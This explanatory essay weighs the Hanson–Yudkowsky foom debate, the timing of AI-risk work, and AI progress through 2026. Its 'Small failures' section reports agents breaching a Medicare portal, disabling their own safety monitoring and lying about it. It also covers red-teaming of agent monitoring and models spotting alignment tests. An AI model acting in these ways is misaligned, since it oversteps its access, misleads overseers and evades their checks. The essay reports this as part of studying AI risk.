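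Dai wanted to start early because the philosophy needed might take so long, largely regardless of when AGI arrives. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019), he argued that deciding how to direct humanity's future requires solving many philosophical problems beyond AI safety. He told Hanson that the safest approaches to alignment might depend on problems that could take a century to solve even if we started now, so a clear ten-year warning would be far too short. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected more from work on the actual systems once people could see them. Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for far longer than a century, so starting early may not be enough. Dai partly allowed for this by recommending a search for approaches that are just as safe without the philosophy.

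They disagreed most sharply about whether the warning had already come. Dai quoted Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty. Hanson called these predictions "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. He argued that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for a century, so such a big change so soon would need a huge, foom-like lump of innovation. But such a lump would not be a foom if several laboratories shared it.

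Hanson also said that people paid to work on a problem always say it deserves more money. Dai answered that he had received only some small prizes, and that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's alignment research.

### Some work keeps better than other work

Three years before Hanson's post, the philosopher Toby Ord sorted out many of these considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which asked when people should do work meant to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. He gave one general reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to understand, so early researchers may study the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or do something others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value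 of the same research done later.

Against this he set four reasons to start:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, the benefit of correcting it is greater the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement.** People and organisations have longer to use skills and influence that they acquire early.
- **Growth.** Savings might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of later work.
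- **Serial depth.** Some research consists of steps that people must take one after another, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, which the comparison with general relativity relies on. The examples he knew from business spanned a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead the research had to start.

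Ord's analysis supports Hanson's case for delaying detailed technical research, at least when the danger is decades away, but not for delaying work to build up the field. The two kinds of work are hard to separate completely. Ord noted that a movement with no concrete research to show would struggle to raise money, recruit people or gain academic respect.

### How likely must a foom be?

A simple calculation, which neither Hanson nor his critics make, shows how the length of the wait affects the argument. Suppose that a saved dollar grows by a factor *G* but is useless if a foom happens first, and that the probability of this is *p*. Suppose also that a dollar's worth of work is equally effective whenever people do it. Spending the dollar now is worth 1, and saving it is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* on average. Spending now is better when

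*p* > 1 − 1/*G*

At 5% a year, *G* is about 4.3 after 30 years, so the probability of foom would have to exceed 77%. After 5 years, *G* is about 1.28 and the threshold is 22%.

Early work may be worth more in a foom, because few other people will have prepared for one. A commenter on Dai's post made a similar point, arguing that if the world without a foom will attract ten times as much funding later, today's funders should concentrate on the world with one. If early work is ten times as valuable when a foom happens, the thresholds fall considerably:

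| Length of wait | Growth of savings (*G*) | Threshold if early work is equally valuable either way | Threshold if it is ten times as valuable in a foom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.28 | 22% | 3% |
| 15 years | 2.08 | 52% | 10% |
| 30 years | 4.32 | 77% | 25% |

Hanson's 2008 estimate of under 1% falls below every threshold here. Yudkowsky's estimate of over 10% would justify spending now if the wait were 5 years and early work were ten times as valuable in a foom. But a probability only slightly above 10% would not justify spending now if the wait were 30 years, even with the tenfold advantage.

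The result also depends on what the saved money can buy. If alignment research is so crowded in 30 years that a dollar then buys only a quarter as much useful work, a dollar saved and invested now will buy only about 1.08 times as much as it would today, and the threshold drops from 77% to about 7%. If savings buy even less, spending now can be the better choice even with no chance of foom. Nearsightedness raises the threshold instead, to about 98% at 30 years if research done now is worth only a tenth as much as later research. So a near deadline or a shortage of researchers can largely replace foom as the reason to start early in Hanson's argument.

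### Planning without a date

The calculation treats the deadline as known, but it isn't. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that would transform the world, but his 80% range ran from 3 years to 100. He argued that we can't wait for this uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are upon us, and by then only blunt, hurried responses will be left. Early arrival doesn't have to be likely to justify preparing for it, just as a mayor should prepare if a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year.

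Some people should still work on projects that take years to have an effect. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. New research fields, organisations and major career changes also take years to produce results. He added that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. In 2014 he had emphasised that early researchers may choose the wrong problem, which makes early direct work less valuable. Both effects can be real, and the balance shifts towards direct work as AI systems become easier to study.

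In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered what people can safely leave to future AI systems. They argued that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and force societies to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. More capable AIs could help with some of these decisions, but not always in time. Before they can help, for example, someone might use AI to establish an autocracy, or might claim most of the resources beyond Earth.

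## Has AI progress since 2017 borne out the case for waiting?

Hanson's advice to wait depended partly on a forecast. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. AI researchers tended to say 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted those dates because researchers gave much later ones when a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs. He thought the two dates should be close, since computers that can do everything more cheaply than people should soon replace them. He preferred to ask people who had worked on one set of problems for twenty years how far they had come, because they remember everything that still doesn't work.

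In 2018, Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years. Hanson called this estimate "crazy extreme". The ten years aren't up, and even if most people still have jobs in 2028, 15% may have been a reasonable estimate. But we can already check how fast AI has been approaching human work.

### Forty-one per cent of what?

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often people judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone extrapolating from twenty years of slow progress would have expected a much smaller gain.

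The 41% figure covers freelance projects, which come with a written brief and end in files that a client can inspect. Most jobs also involve colleagues, interruptions and problems that nobody has assigned, so the figure doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs. A client who hired this agent would also get unsatisfactory work more than half the time, and would need someone competent to identify it.

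It is still unclear how much the gap between clean and messy work matters. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a podcast episode from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, treats it as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it include simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers handle the staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

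*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues from AI companies' revenue and test results that anyone who expects very long timelines now has the burden of proof. But economists mostly expect AI to have modest effects on economic growth. In a survey the paper reports, they projected 3.5% annual growth by 2050, even if AI outperformed top humans at research, coding and leadership by 2030.

Hanson's estimate of a century therefore looks much too long for work that people can do at a computer and check afterwards, but his doubts about a sudden economic upheaval are still fairly mainstream. The shorter timeline matters more for AI-risk work, because an AI that can break into computer systems is dangerous even if it hasn't raised productivity.

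### How far ahead is the leader?

Being close to AGI doesn't by itself make a foom likely, because a foom also needs one project to leave the others behind. On 23 November 2026 two rivals, Anthropic and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a famous question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described the episode in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

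Other comparisons show larger gaps. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored around 21%. But Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had described in a system card two months earlier, also scored around 21%. A lead that large can apparently open within a couple of months, and a rival might close it as quickly.

The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leaders. Hanson discussed them in Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from about 2026. He expected that if governments let the market compete, nobody would win, prices would fall to the cost of running the models, and investors in Anthropic or OpenAI would lose their money.

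However, public comparisons may understate a private lead, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. Computing power is also much harder to copy than an idea. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

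Yudkowsky based his 2008 case for locality on the difficulty of moving knowledge between AIs. Moving knowledge between them has since become much easier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on answers written by its own model, R1, which made the smaller models much better at reasoning. The industry has also largely settled on one family of designs, as Hanson predicted.

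Yudkowsky predicted better than Hanson how AIs would acquire knowledge. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says Yudkowsky was obviously right that Cyc was not promising. Today's best systems don't need it, and Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and within three days it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a human champion in 2016. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such speed, because reality had turned out more extreme than his position in the debate with Hanson. He stressed that discarding centuries of human Go knowledge had made the program play better.

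Language models complicate that lesson because they combine a fairly simple general method, which fits Yudkowsky's view, with a vast stock of content learned from human writing, which fits Hanson's. They also became powerful without first rewriting themselves, the process that drove the 2008 foom scenario. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said that the language-model approach had gone further than he had expected.

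Yudkowsky hasn't given up the older story. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, it takes up roughly the first two-thirds of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

OpenAI published the most detailed figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

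Google DeepMind had described a different experience a month earlier, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may not have meant that progress had measurably sped up, or the pace may have changed.

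OpenAI's and DeepMind's figures conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks that people do one after another, and AI does 46% of them instantly. The project still takes 54% as long as before, so it runs at most 1.85 times as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers hand over only some of their tasks and have to check the results. The limit rises steeply as AI's share nears 100%, reaching 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Yudkowsky made much the same point about Engelbart's tools in 2008.

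This is why full automation matters so much to forecasters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that he had reluctantly come to believe AI would soon take over the whole research process. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, published the same month, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but disputes the usual conclusion that automating AI research is enough to produce superintelligence.

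Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to quantify that step in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by modelling what would happen after AI could replace every human researcher at a laboratory. They held hardware fixed, so all progress came from better software, and guessed that software would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as before.

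Progress then speeds up if *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is above one, because each improvement provides more than enough research effort to produce the next. Progress slows down if *r* is below one. Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They also set limits on how far software could improve.

After running the model over these ranges and adjusting for what it left out, they guessed that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. They acknowledged that the results depended heavily on guesswork. The range for *r* includes both explosion and fizzle, so the question Yudkowsky raised in 2008 remains open.

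Even a large acceleration might not give one project control of the world. Suppose the leading laboratory is six months ahead when its progress triples in speed, and its rival speeds up just as much on reaching the same point six months later. By then the leader is ahead by what would have been eighteen months of progress at the old rate, although the rival is still six months behind on the calendar. Whether that lead is enough to take control depends on what eighteen months of progress can do, and whether the leader can use it before the rival catches up.

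### Small failures, some of them seen late

As Hanson expected, AI has gone wrong first in small, concrete ways that people could learn from. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

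The Australian government didn't hear about the breach until September. A car crash is a useful warning because everyone can see it, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows that its agent has broken in somewhere. The rest of society can respond only once the developer reports it.

In two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, even with a concrete failure to examine.

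Access to real systems has helped in other ways. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) lists several ways an agent could have escaped notice. When the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors all of them for its most capable models. Hanson recommended this kind of failure analysis, which works from a particular design.

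But tests before release are becoming harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Good results are then weaker evidence than they used to be, and a failure may appear only once people are relying on the system. Hanson's case for waiting assumes that problems will become visible in time, and that assumption is weaker if models can recognise tests, even without a foom.

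### Two early research programmes

In June 2017, two months before Hanson's post, Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI's behaviour and asked which was better. A separate network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the AI. With this method, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to define a good backflip in code. The training used about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

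OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT. One reader of Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) thought GPT-4 was fairly clearly aligned, at least compared with reports of the raw model, but acknowledged that this might all be deception.

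So early work can be useful, but this example only partly counts against Hanson. Christiano and his colleagues experimented on video games and simulated robots that already existed, and made progress on problems they could see. Their method also made chatbots much better products, so companies would have had a strong reason to invent something like it anyway. And a system that learns from human approval can learn to please people rather than help them. Christiano later raised a similar worry about goals that are easy to measure.

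The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, studied much more abstract questions, such as how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, and how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself. Its researchers produced some admired theory, but no method that companies use to train today's models.

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. Yudkowsky had already said in a post on April Fools' Day 2022 that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard" (cited in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

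Hanson could take this as evidence that research without a concrete system makes no progress. MIRI concluded nearly the opposite, that the problem was too hard to solve in the time left. Its lack of success fits both accounts, and we can't tell from it whether starting ten years earlier would have helped. The years of argument did bring many more people into AI safety, which has some value if, as Ord thinks, it is worth building up a field early.

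Hanson's objection to the more practical kind of early research always depended on how soon he expected human-level AI. When AI Impacts described Christiano's proposals to him in 2019, he said he had no objection to them if broad human-level AI was likely within twenty years using the techniques of the time, but he thought that was unlikely.

### What would change Hanson's mind?

Hanson has changed his forecasts very little since then. In 2023 he put the chance that a fast AI takeoff would end the world at under 1%, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He argued that people already use code to improve code, and everything else to improve everything else, wherever the gains are largest, and that this produces the growth we see. A foom would therefore require that something very important suddenly become much easier to do. The same year, in a passage quoted in *Contra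 Hanson on AI Risk*, he placed the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries".

Hanson also broke foom into separate requirements that year. He wrote that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies long kept secret within one project are each quite rare. If they were independent, the combination would be rarer still. But a commenter pointed out that the first two seem correlated, since an AI able to improve itself would probably advance both fast and broadly.

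In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson remained sceptical of a sudden, concentrated takeoff, though he granted that it is too early to rule one out. He said excitement about AI has come in bursts about every thirty years for over a century, and bet that the current one is not the last. He expected AI to triple the size of the software industry, an effect as large as the internet's or somewhat larger. That would be just enough to keep the world economy doubling about every twenty years, as it has for a century.

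He also thought it too early for a new system of AI regulation, because "not much is going wrong at all", though he may have been speaking before OpenAI disclosed most of its incidents. He said regulation works best once something concrete has gone wrong repeatedly, and it is fair to say that this has happened in 2026.

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised to hear anyone with broad experience of AI say that the field was almost there, and that this might change his mind. By early 2026 many experts were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Hanson could reply that people have said such things in every boom, and that some of these experts have companies to promote. But he can't dismiss them entirely, because he called experienced researchers the best source on how close we are.

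Most of all, he wanted to see lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He suggested experiments that varied a system's architecture separately from the effort that went into it. A 10% gain from a better architecture would hardly affect when AGI arrived, but a gain of 10 or 100 times might suddenly put one team far ahead.

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments much like this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of it came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This was the largest architectural advance of the period, and it looks like the lump Hanson asked for, although its benefit grew with computing power and so arrived over years as companies built larger models. The advance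 was not local, because Google's researchers had published the transformer openly in June 2017 and every rival could use it.

Mathematics has seen an even more abrupt change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. The previous record for a full year was four. Hanson had expected AI to do well at mathematics, but said this hardly mattered compared with software because mathematics is such a small industry. Industry size is a reasonable way to weigh economic effects, but a poor way to judge how close AI is to doing research.

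His other proposed indicator was job automation. He had studied ratings of how automated about 800 types of American jobs were, and found that the factors predicting automation had barely changed in twenty years. A break in that pattern would suggest that something new was happening. He admitted that this indicator would mainly help people decide when to prepare for effects on jobs and investment, not whether to start working on more distant dangers.

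Hanson no longer advises waiting to prepare for job losses. He bets that this boom will pass like the others, but he told Info-Tech that people should set up insurance as soon as possible against losing their work to robots, because any boom might be the last. The same reasoning would support some early work on the risk of losing control of AI, if that work is cheap enough and can't simply be bought later.
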